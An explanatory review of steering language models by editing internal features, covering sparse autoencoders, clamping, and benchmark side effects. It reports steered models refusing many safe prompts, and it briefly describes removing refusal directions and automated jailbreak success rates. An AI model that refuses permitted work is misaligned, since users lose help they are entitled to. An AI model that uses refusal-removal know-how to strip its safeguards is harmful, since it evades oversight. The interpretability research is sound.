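# Side effects of intervening on a language model's internal features, singly and in combination

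## What does it mean to intervene on an internal feature?

Feature steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its internal activity while it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. A researcher finds a direction in the internal activity that seems to represent a concept, then pushes the activity along that direction or against it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known demonstration. When the researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering is attractive because it offers a separate control for each concept, but a demonstration like this doesn't show whether changing one feature also affects other things, such as the model's ability to do long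 division.

### Where the edit happens

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. Steering experiments mostly edit the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection, computes an output and adds it back to the stream.

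Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. The same is true of a researcher's edit, so a vector added at layer 12 is part of the input to layer 13 and every later layer. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another, can then carry the edit's effects to later tokens.

The stream is also crowded. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. By Elhage and colleagues' count, the first half of a 50-layer model has about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

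### More concepts than dimensions

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. A network can still store more than two features in a plane if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks trained on artificial data, with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

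Features whose directions are not at right angles interfere with each other. If feature directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so switching on one feature at strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, because two of them are rarely active at once and the network can filter out small false readings. Having many dimensions also helps, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

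It is less certain how far this carries over to a real language model. The toy-model work called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), still describes a trained network's features as usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from its activations or weights.

### The sparse autoencoder and what it misses

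One common estimator is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder looks at the activation and gives each feature a number, zero for most of them. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that number and adds up the results. For an activation h this gives

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + e

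where f₁ is how active the first feature is, d₁ is its decoder direction, b is a constant offset and e is the reconstruction error, meaning whatever the SAE failed to capture. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

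Much of the activation can be in e, and the model uses it. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) replaced an activation in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with its SAE reconstruction, leaving out e and changing no features. The loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) rose by 0.86 in the base version and 0.89 in the chat version. In the usual natural-log units, that divides the probability of the correct next token by about 2.4 on average. Anyone who steered through such a reconstruction would attribute the SAE's damage to the feature. The standard remedy is to compute e first, edit the features, and then add e back. If no feature is changed, the sum is exactly h, and the model behaves as it would without the SAE.

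Adding the error back does not show that the dictionary is right. Shi and colleagues cite a test in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A feature's label ("bridges", "code errors") is a hypothesis about what its direction represents, and steering is one way to test it.

### Ways of intervening

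The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the decoder direction:

h′ = h + a·d

Here a is the steering strength, and every token that the researcher steers gets the same push, whatever was there before.

Clamping instead sets the feature's activation to a chosen value c. Swap f for c in the sum above, keep the error, and every other term cancels:

h′ = h + (c − f)·d

When a feature is clamped to a value c, the size of the change depends on how active the feature already was. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token of every input, usually with c between −10 and 10 times the feature's highest recorded activation. Far beyond that range, the model's output becomes incoherent. Clamping to a high value amplifies the feature. Clamping to zero, which researchers often call ablation, removes the feature's own contribution.

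Removing a feature can turn out to be too weak. Farrell and colleagues wanted Google's Gemma models to lose hazardous biological knowledge. They took one question that activated a feature for evolution and natural selection, and set the feature to zero. The model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. It switched to a wrong option only when they pushed the feature down to about −18 or −20. An SAE of this kind never produces negative activations by itself, but nothing stops a researcher from writing one in, and the effect is a push in the opposite direction. Their main method therefore set the feature to a fixed negative value −c, and only where the feature was active:

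h′ = h + (−c − f)·d where f > 0, and h′ = h elsewhere

Counting a feature as "active" requires a cut-off. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) raised the cut-off slightly above zero because, they report, at most 19% of their SAE's features ever reached exactly zero. That is hard to reconcile with the sparsity of a closely related SAE in the Farrell experiments, where about 59 of 16,000 features were active at a time. Two experiments that use the same formula with different cut-offs may edit quite different sets of tokens.

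A steering vector can be built without an SAE. The researcher averages the model's activations on each of two contrasting sets of examples and takes the difference, v. The edit has the same form as plain addition, written h′ = h + λv in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), where λ is the strength. But v captures anything that separates the two sets, including differences the researcher didn't want.

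### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and an SAE has found three features in it: bridges, with direction (1, 0); tourism, with direction (0.6, 0.8); and tax law, with direction (−0.6, 0.8). The offset b is zero.

Token A comes from a sentence about the Golden Gate. The SAE gives the bridges feature a value of 2, tourism 1 and tax law 0, so its reconstruction is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The true activation is (2.7, 0.6), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.2). Token B comes from a hotel review that doesn't mention a bridge. The SAE gives tourism a value of 1.5 and the other two features 0, so its reconstruction is (0.9, 1.2). The true activation is (1.0, 1.1), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.1).

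Suppose the average activation is (2.5, 1.0) on texts about bridges and (1.2, 0.6) on other texts. The steering vector is the difference, v = (1.3, 0.4), which equals the bridge direction plus half of the tourism direction.

| Intervention | Token A, bridges at 2 | Token B, bridges at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.7, 0.6) | (1.0, 1.1) |
| Add 3·d | (5.7, 0.6) | (4.0, 1.1) |
| Clamp to 10 | (10.7, 0.6) | (11.0, 1.1) |
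| Clamp to 0 | (0.7, 0.6) | (1.0, 1.1) |
| Clamp to −5 only where active | (−4.3, 0.6) | (1.0, 1.1) |
| Add steering vector, 3·v | (6.6, 1.8) | (4.9, 2.3) |

Clamping to zero and the conditional negative clamp leave token B unchanged, while adding the decoder direction, adding a steering vector and clamping high all change it. A conditional clamp can't alter the answer to an exam question if the feature stays inactive throughout the question and answer, so any harm it does must come from questions where the feature fires. Adding a vector can change the answer even when the feature is inactive throughout. The conditional clamp is less local than the table suggests, though, because an edit at one token can affect later tokens through attention.

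For token B, adding 3 along the bridge direction also raises the reading along the tourism direction from 1.48 to 3.28, because the two directions overlap.

On token B, where the bridges feature is inactive, clamping to 10 is the same as adding 10·d. Since any one feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, clamping to a high value and adding usually have the same effect, and descriptions don't always distinguish them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes its method as adding a constant along the feature, but for details it refers readers to the Claude 3 Sonnet work, which clamped. The two methods differ where the feature is already active. A clamp to 1 would lower bridges on token A and raise it on token B, so the same setting suppresses the feature in some contexts and amplifies it in others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan,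 2026) uses addition to avoid this sign flip.

"Clamping" can also mean setting the activation's whole component along a direction, without using an SAE to estimate how much of that component belongs to the feature. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) clamps a text-to-speech model's activations in this sense and treats "directional ablation" as a clamp to zero. In the example, directional ablation turns token A into (0, 0.6) and token B into (0, 1.1). It changes the hotel review, which the SAE version left unchanged, because the tourism direction and the error both have components along the bridge direction.

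It is unclear whether the choice between adding and this second kind of clamping matters much in practice. The speech paper argues that repeated additive pushes build up as the model continues from its own steered output, while a clamp's push shrinks to zero as the model reaches the target level. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) tested both operations with steering vectors and reports no essential difference.

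### Target effects, side effects and general capability

The target effect of an intervention is the change in behaviour that the researcher wants, such as wrong answers to questions about bioweapons. A side effect is any other change in what the model can do or tends to do. Duan uses the term for two things that can be measured closer to the intervention: variation across contexts in how the intervention affects the output, and the spread of activity into other features. These may well be warning signs, but a disturbed feature doesn't by itself show that the model has lost an ability.

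General capability means performance on knowledge, reasoning and language tasks unrelated to the target effect. Researchers usually estimate it with benchmarks, often MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school history to college computer science, on which blind guessing scores 25%. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question, so guessing scores far lower. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and the model has to produce the number itself. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmarks in a typical way, with MMLU measuring general knowledge and GSM8K measuring mathematical reasoning.

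The location of the edit also matters for these scores. Anthropic steered the entire prompt, both question and answer, and noted that this may have made its results less precise. A model that fails an exam question under such steering may have lost the relevant knowledge or misread the question.

Two questions remain. The first is whether an intervention that achieves its target effect leaves general capability intact, and how anyone would detect a loss. The second is whether the side effects add up when someone changes several features at once. Suppose one intervention lowers a model's MMLU score by 2 points and another lowers it by 3. If the side effects add up, the two together should lower it by 5. A measured loss of 9 points would mean that the damage compounds, while a loss of 3 would mean that it partly cancels. The interaction is the difference between the measured loss and the predicted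 one.

Two additions at the same layer combine exactly, giving h + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. But every later layer is nonlinear, so the losses from the two edits don't necessarily add.

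## Does changing one feature lower scores on unrelated tests?

Changing a feature strongly enough does lower scores on unrelated tests. As researchers amplify a feature more and more, test scores typically stay roughly level up to some point and then fall steeply. Researchers disagree about whether amplifying a feature can have a useful effect before that point. Two studies from late 2024 first raised this question and reached different answers.

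### Twenty-nine features of Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024 Anthropic steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, one at a time, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. Most of the features had labels related to social bias or politics, such as awareness of gender bias, opposition to abortion or political neutrality. A few had unrelated labels, such as Asian food and refusal. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) lists all 29. The study doesn't define its scale, but a strength of 5 probably means five times the feature's highest recorded activation, as in the earlier Claude 3 Sonnet work.

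To check unrelated abilities, the researchers used MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. MMLU accuracy followed much the same curve for all 29 features. It was highest between −5 and 5, a range Anthropic called the "sweet spot", and dropped sharply outside it. Most features showed a similar pattern on PubMedQA.

The appendix gives an example of what happens beyond it. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. With the gender-bias feature set to 5, the model completed it with "she" and added a remark about nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, the model ignored the sentence and talked about women in elementary teaching.

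The flat part of the curve rules out a large loss in accuracy between −5 and 5, but not a small one, because the accuracy estimates are noisy. Anthropic drew ten answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the accuracy. If the model gets a question right half of the time, an estimate from ten answers is typically off by about 16 percentage points. Most of that error averages out over a long test, but the curves still fluctuated near zero, and Anthropic warned that the method could miss subtle effects.

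Steering within the sweet spot still changed other scores. On BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on social stereotypes, Anthropic found that moving the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't particularly respond to text about age. The feature for opposition to abortion raised anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected. It also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs raised them by only 3.9%.

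Steering may not be the only cause of the spillover, because ordinary prompts had similar effects. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when the researchers told it that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51% of the time when they told it that it generally opposed abortion. Some of the spillover from the abortion feature probably reflects how political opinions occur together in the text the model learned from.

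### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues wanted to make a model refuse harmful requests more often. They worked mainly with Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that most increased refusals of harmful prompts. A second feature from the same search also increased refusals, but less.

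The table gives their results in percent. The refusal columns come from WildGuard, a set of safe and harmful prompts, often disguised with role play or hypotheticals. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Intervention on Phi-3 Mini | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
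| Main refusal feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Main refusal feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Second refusal feature at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |

Steering with the main feature had the intended effect but substantially lowered scores on unrelated tests. At strength 10, MMLU fell by about 10 points and GSM8K by 12.5. Raising the strength to 12 roughly halved the remaining GSM8K score. Most of this loss came from the steering itself. When the researchers passed activations through the SAE without steering, MMLU fell by only 2.3 points and GSM8K rose by 3.2.

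Refusals don't seem to explain the steered model's lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in the benchmark answers and found none. The losses by subject don't fit that explanation either. Scores fell in all 57 MMLU subjects. Marketing, which has few questions likely to trigger a refusal, fell from 89% to 41%, while virology, where refusals would be more plausible, fell only from 50% to 36%. College mathematics lost just 5 points, but it started at 35%, not far above chance.

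Part of the steered model's loss on MMLU seems to come from a bias toward option C, which it chose far more often than any other, rather than from missing knowledge. Correct answers are spread about evenly over the four letters, so a model that always chose C would score about 25%, and the steered model scored between 25% and 27% in the three high-school history subjects. This bias can't explain the loss on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice. One GSM8K question asks how many units are empty in a building with 15 floors and 8 units on each, if three quarters of the units are occupied. The correct answer is 30, but the steered model answered 270, which is more than the building's total of 120 units.

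### The philosophy feature and the Llama runs

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether refusal is a special case, since it might be closely tied to everything else a chat model does. They amplified a feature for Western philosophy in the same model and found that this could lower benchmark scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature. The model also began to invent things, such as that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They concluded that the losses come from feature steering in general and have little to do with safety in particular.

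The control is weaker than it sounds because it is only one feature, and that philosophy feature came from the same Molotov refusal as the others. In the initial search, it also raised refusals of safe prompts from about 6% to 30%, as measured by the automatic classifier. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Anthropic ran a matched random control, so their experiments can't distinguish a feature's effect from that of any intervention of the same size.

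The runs on a second model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, are more informative. In the main text O'Brien and colleagues report a single strength, a clamp of 2.5, and describe the same trade-off as in Phi-3 Mini. Their appendix has the whole sweep for two refusal features, at strengths from 0.5 to 8. Here is the part where the scores turn, again in percent:

| Intervention on Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
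|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| Feature 28305 at 1.5 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Feature 28305 at 2 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 76.6 |
| Feature 28305 at 2.5 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 64.6 | 60.7 |
| Feature 28305 at 3 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 7.1 |
| Feature 22992 at 1.5 | 70.2 | 66.2 | 64.6 | 79.0 |
| Feature 22992 at 2 | 73.1 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| Feature 22992 at 2.5 | 76.5 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 38.9 |
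| Feature 22992 at 3 | 81.0 | 57.6 | 24.0 | 6.8 |

A clamp of 2.5 is in the range where performance drops steeply. The GSM8K score fell from 77% at a clamp of 2 to 7% at 3. At 1.5, clamping feature 28305 raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13 points and refusals of safe ones by about 4. It lowered the MMLU score by 2.4 points and did not lower scores on the other two tests. This modest gain with little loss is roughly what Anthropic meant by a sweet spot.

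### Why did the two studies disagree?

Both studies found that scores on unrelated tests fell little at low steering strength and collapsed at high strength. They differ on whether the intended effect appeared before scores fell. In Claude 3 Sonnet, some features changed political answers by around 50% before MMLU scores changed much. In Phi-3 Mini, the refusal feature had most of its effect at strengths that already lowered scores. O'Brien and colleagues tested it against an automated attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it gets through. The attack succeeded 91% of the time without steering, 82% with the feature clamped at 6, 70% at 8, 41% at 10, and 10% at 12.

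*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) attempted to replicate Anthropic's steering results and found a qualitatively similar sweet spot. It objects, however, that Anthropic's range shows only where steering avoids damaging the model, not that steering has any effect there. The objection is fair for the MMLU curve but too harsh for the study as a whole, because steering did change answers on abortion. It does apply to some features, such as an immigration feature that is harmless but nearly useless because it moves immigration answers by only 3.9%.

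The two studies differed in so many ways that several explanations are possible.

Anthropic describes amplifying a feature by adding a constant, while O'Brien and colleagues clamped the feature to a fixed value, but the two methods usually have the same effect. Anthropic suggested that multiplying a feature's existing activation might be gentler, because it doesn't change inactive features. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with their main refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. Multiplying by 100 left the MMLU score at 67.7% but produced no extra refusals on a second set of harmful prompts, 90.5% of which the model already refused. Multiplying by 250 cut the MMLU score to 43.7%. The feature must have been slightly active on ordinary exam questions, because multiplying an inactive feature would not have lowered the score.

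**Model size.** Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but it is presumably much larger than Phi-3 Mini. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that size matters. It measured the strength needed for refusal-related features in Google's Gemma 2 models to change refusal behaviour by a target amount. At layer 20, 88 of 100 features in the 2-billion-parameter model reached the target within the tested range of strengths, compared with 73 of 75 in the 9-billion-parameter model. However, layer 20 is relatively earlier in the larger model, and the larger model's features needed a slightly higher strength on average. Size also doesn't guarantee protection from side effects, since changing a single feature can severely lower the scores of a 12-billion-parameter model, as described below.

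O'Brien and colleagues steered at layer 6 in both Phi-3 Mini and Llama, because their SAEs had the lowest training loss there. They did not repeat the steering at other layers. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, the share of features that failed to reach the threshold rose from 12% at layer 20 to 27% at layer 22, so the layer affects how strongly a feature must be steered. These experiments don't show whether the layer also affects how much damage steering does for a given target effect.

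Anthropic's SAE had 34 million features, and O'Brien's had 24,576. A larger SAE may split broad features into narrower ones, which both teams suggested could make steering more precise. The limited evidence doesn't show a big effect. In the Gemma 2 tests, going from 16,000 to 65,000 features barely changed the steering strength required. Duan compared SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features in Llama 3.1 8B. In the larger one, a feature's properties still predicted its side effects, but using those predictions to pick features with few side effects worked less reliably. Neither comparison included benchmark scores.

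Anthropic's two capability tests require short answers, whereas GSM8K requires several steps of arithmetic. In Llama, feature 22992 at strength 2.5 lowered the MMLU score by only 6 points but halved the GSM8K score. Researchers who relied on MMLU would have judged that strength fairly safe. If Claude 3 Sonnet had a similar weakness, Anthropic's tests could have missed it.

In the Llama sweep, the side effects depended on which feature was changed. Feature 28305 at 2 and feature 22992 at 2.5 produced the same refusal rate on harmful prompts, 76.5%, with the same model, layer, SAE and operation. But one lowered GSM8K by 2 points and TruthfulQA by 1, while the other lowered them by 40 and 16. The two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini also differ in their side effects, but that comparison is less direct because their target effects don't match.

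Duan's measurements are consistent with this. In each of four models, he steered 300 features one at a time and measured how much each one disturbed other features later in the network. Some caused much less disturbance than others, and he could partly predict which from measurements made before steering, though a measurement that predicted well in one model often predicted poorly in another.

The way researchers choose features may worsen the damage to unrelated abilities. They usually look for features that activate on the relevant text, but Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that these features seldom have a clear effect on the output. Steering worked two to three times better after they discarded features with little effect on the output. Such features need stronger steering to change behaviour, and stronger steering damages other abilities. That last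 step is an inference, but it would explain why one team finds a steering strength that changes behaviour without much damage and another doesn't.

All 29 of Anthropic's features, including the one for refusal, had the same sweet spot for steering strength, which counts against choice of feature as the explanation. Measuring strength relative to each feature's own maximum may have evened out the differences between features, or MMLU may have been too insensitive to show them. Choice of feature is still the best supported of the six explanations, because it is the only one tested in a comparison that kept nearly everything else fixed.

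### Newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly reproduced the curve. The closest study to a repeat of the founding ones is *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, by Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025). They steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model at layer 12 with four kinds of vector, including the decoder direction of a single SAE feature. They scaled every vector to the same length, so the strengths are comparable across methods. With all four, MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores stayed close to the baseline below a strength of 50. They fell sharply between 50 and 150, and approached zero above 150. That is far below chance, so the model can no longer have been producing valid answers.

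"Close to the baseline" is imprecise here too, because Soo and colleagues used only the first five questions from each MMLU subject, 285 in all, and a score on that many questions has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points. They also measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The single SAE features began to raise perplexity at strengths below 40, a lower threshold than for the other vectors.

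In a test on a more recent model, the effect again depended heavily on which feature was changed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) amplified three candidate "reasoning" features in Google's Gemma 3 12B, each at a single strength. The researchers tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

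| Intervention on Gemma 3 12B | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The same setting lowered scores severely with one feature and only a little with another. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers on many questions. The AIME scores deserve less weight because the test seems to have only 30 questions (26.7% is 8 out of 30). These changes are also not strictly side effects, because amplifying a reasoning feature is meant to change performance on reasoning tests.

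*Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested steering as a way to improve reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. Accuracy rose with steering strength up to an intermediate level and then fell, and at high strengths many answers were meaningless.

The useful range of strengths varies a lot. *Breaking the Block* (2025) compared a feature in a Qwen model with one in Llama 3.1 8B on the task of writing a cover letter. Strengths from 50 to 100 improved the Qwen model's letter, while the Llama model's output deteriorated above about 25. The evidence is sample outputs rather than benchmark scores, and a strength of 25 may be a much larger intervention in one model than in another. Still, a setting that is safe in one model can't be assumed to be safe in another.

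These later experiments found that the pattern persists in open models of up to about 12 billion parameters, but none of them tested a frontier model.

### Suppressing a feature

Suppressing a feature has tended to lower unrelated scores less than amplifying it, at least when suppression only removes the feature's current contribution. The size of that contribution limits the size of the edit, while amplification and large negative pushes have no such limit. In Anthropic's sweep, accuracy fell at steering strengths below −5 much as it did at strengths above 5.

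Farrell and colleagues suppressed one biology feature without lowering unrelated scores. More recent evidence on removal comes mostly from refusal directions, which are steering vectors rather than SAE features. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested each on 1,000 MMLU questions. Five models' scores changed by less than 1 point, usually upwards, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. As a control, the study also removed a random direction from each model, which changed no score by more than 0.6 points. Qwen3-32B's 2.1-point drop was larger, but on 1,000 questions it could still be due to chance.

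Results are worse on harder tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) removed a refusal direction from four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and tested them on AIME 2025, the hardest subset of GPQA, and a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Scores fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, typically by 5–30% of the original score. If removal had no effect and each result were a coin flip, ten or more of the twelve scores would fall only about 2% of the time.

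These two studies used different models and directions, so the choice of tests may not fully explain the different results. But the MMLU check allowed the model only four tokens per answer, enough to name a letter but too few to reason. A reasoning model generates thousands of tokens with the direction removed before it answers, and an early mistake can make the rest of its reasoning wrong.

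## Why would changing one feature affect unrelated abilities?

There are four main explanations. The feature's direction may overlap with the directions of other features. Later layers may turn the edit into changes in many other features. A strong edit may push activations outside their normal range. The feature may also perform a function, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, that many unrelated tasks rely on. More than one explanation may apply at once. The evidence for each is partial, because most experiments measure internal activity or output probabilities and don't trace a wrong exam answer back to its cause.

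### Overlapping directions

Take two features with directions d and g, both of length 1, and suppose the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2 (an angle of about 78 degrees). The reading along g is the dot product h·g. Adding 10 units of d changes it to

(h + 10d)·g = h·g + 10(d·g) = h·g + 2

So the reading along g rises by 2, although the researcher meant to change only d. With a cosine of −0.2, the reading would fall by 2. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind, because it can make a feature look active when it isn't.

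A cosine of 0.2 is realistic for features that are close neighbours. Duan measured the average size of the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbours in the SAE's dictionary, and found 0.18 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.26 in Llama 3.1 8B. The average was higher in two older and much smaller models, at 0.37 in Pythia-70M and 0.39 in GPT-2-small. Most pairs of features are much closer to perpendicular than these neighbours are.

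These overlaps are larger than the limited number of dimensions would explain. If about 25,000 directions pointed at random in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2-small, a feature's nearest neighbours would have cosine similarities of roughly 0.15 with it. Some of the excess may come from SAEs splitting one concept into several near-duplicate features, and some may reflect related meanings. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly attributed side effects to random overlap, and suggests that features may overlap because their concepts are related. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental from structural interference. In its example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane while heads and tails lie along a separate axis, so changing "rock" would disturb "paper" but not "heads".

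Overlap between related concepts could explain why changing a feature related to abortion in Claude 3 Sonnet also affected its responses about immigration. It less plausibly explains why changing a refusal feature would damage arithmetic.

Crowding also has an advantage. According to *Look Before You Steer*, steering a crowded feature changes refusal behaviour at a lower strength than steering an isolated one. Steering a crowded feature may disturb more neighbouring features at a given strength but require less strength, so choosing the most isolated feature won't necessarily reduce the total damage.

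### Effects in later layers

The overlap between d and g describes what happens at the edited layer, but whether it matters depends on what later layers do with it. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) studied a feature at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and found features with similar decoder directions in the adjacent layers. Features farther from layer 28 tended to be less similar and to have weaker steering effects. But adding the original feature's vector at earlier layers steered the model about as well as adding it at layer 28, which is consistent with the residual stream carrying the vector forward.

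Calculus gives an estimate of how much a later feature will change. Let φ(h) be the later feature's activity when the activation at the edited layer is h. Steering moves the activation along the line h + t·d, with t going from 0 to the steering strength a. By the chain rule, the slope of φ at the start of that line is ∇φ(h)·d, where the gradient ∇φ(h) is a vector that gives φ's response to a small nudge in each dimension. If the slope stays roughly constant along the way, then

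change in φ ≈ a · (∇φ(h)·d)

The example with cosine 0.2 is a special case in which φ is linear with gradient g everywhere, so the estimate is exact. In a real model, the gradient depends on all the layers between the edit and the later feature. That feature can change a lot even if its own direction is perpendicular to d, and the same edit can have different effects in different contexts because the gradient changes with h.

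The estimate is only reliable for small edits. Its leading error grows with the square of the steering strength a, so doubling a roughly quadruples the error. Thresholds cause a more abrupt failure. Suppose a later feature is active only when some internal score is above 0. The score is currently −1, and each unit of steering raises it by 0.3. At strength 1 the score is −0.7 and the feature stays off. At strength 10 the score is 2 and the feature is on. The estimated change in the feature is zero in both cases, because an inactive feature has no slope at the starting point. Attention and the rescaling of activations between layers are also nonlinear.

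Test scores can stay flat and then fall even when the change inside the model is linear. If the right answer starts well ahead of the wrong ones, a steadily shrinking lead doesn't affect accuracy until it reaches zero.

### Can side effects be predicted before steering?

This estimate partly motivated Duan's experiments (June 2026) on 300 features in each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. He added each feature's decoder direction at strength 1 to the final token of 48-token Wikipedia passages. The feature was highly active in some passages and weak or inactive in others, and a third group of passages was random. He then recorded the change in the logits (the model's scores for every possible next token) and in a fixed set of frequently active SAE features one to four layers later.

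He measured two kinds of side effect:

- **Stability** is how consistently steering pushes the output in the same direction. Each passage gives a vector of logit changes, and stability is the average cosine between these vectors and their mean. The signed version penalises passages where the push is reversed, while the absolute version ignores the sign.
- **Collateral spread** is how many features in the later panel change by more than 0.05. The main version divides this count by the size of the logit change, so that a feature with a strong effect on the output doesn't automatically look worse.

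The panel count includes both wanted and unwanted changes. For example, amplifying a bridge feature should activate later features about bridges, but the count includes these as collateral too.

The predictors came from four groups of measurements that require no steering: the geometry of the SAE's directions, including crowding; how often and how evenly the feature activates; which features are active alongside it; and its direct-logit footprint, the effect its decoder direction would have on the logits if it skipped all the later layers. Duan combined them in a linear regression, leaving out the strength of the feature's normal activations, and tested the regression on held-out features. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The stability column uses the signed version, and the last two columns use the plain count of changed features.

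| Model | Best single predictor of a side effect | Its correlation | Stability, all predictors | Collateral, all predictors | Collateral, geometry only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Crowding, for collateral | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct-logit footprint, for collateral | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Length of the encoder vector, for stability | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
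| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct-logit footprint, for collateral | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

In all four models, the combined predictors did better on average than a feature's activation frequency or activation strength alone, but the best single predictor varied by model. Geometry predicted collateral spread fairly well in GPT-2-small and Llama but hardly at all in Pythia, which counts against overlap as a general explanation. Gemma was the hardest model to predict. Its correlation for the absolute version of stability was only 0.03, and the remaining results weakened after Duan corrected for the size of the effect.

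He then tested whether the predictions helped in choosing features. In each model, he ranked unused features by predicted stability and collateral spread, picked 25 to 32 predicted to be "clean" and the same number predicted to be "messy", and steered both groups on new passages. Higher stability and lower collateral are better.

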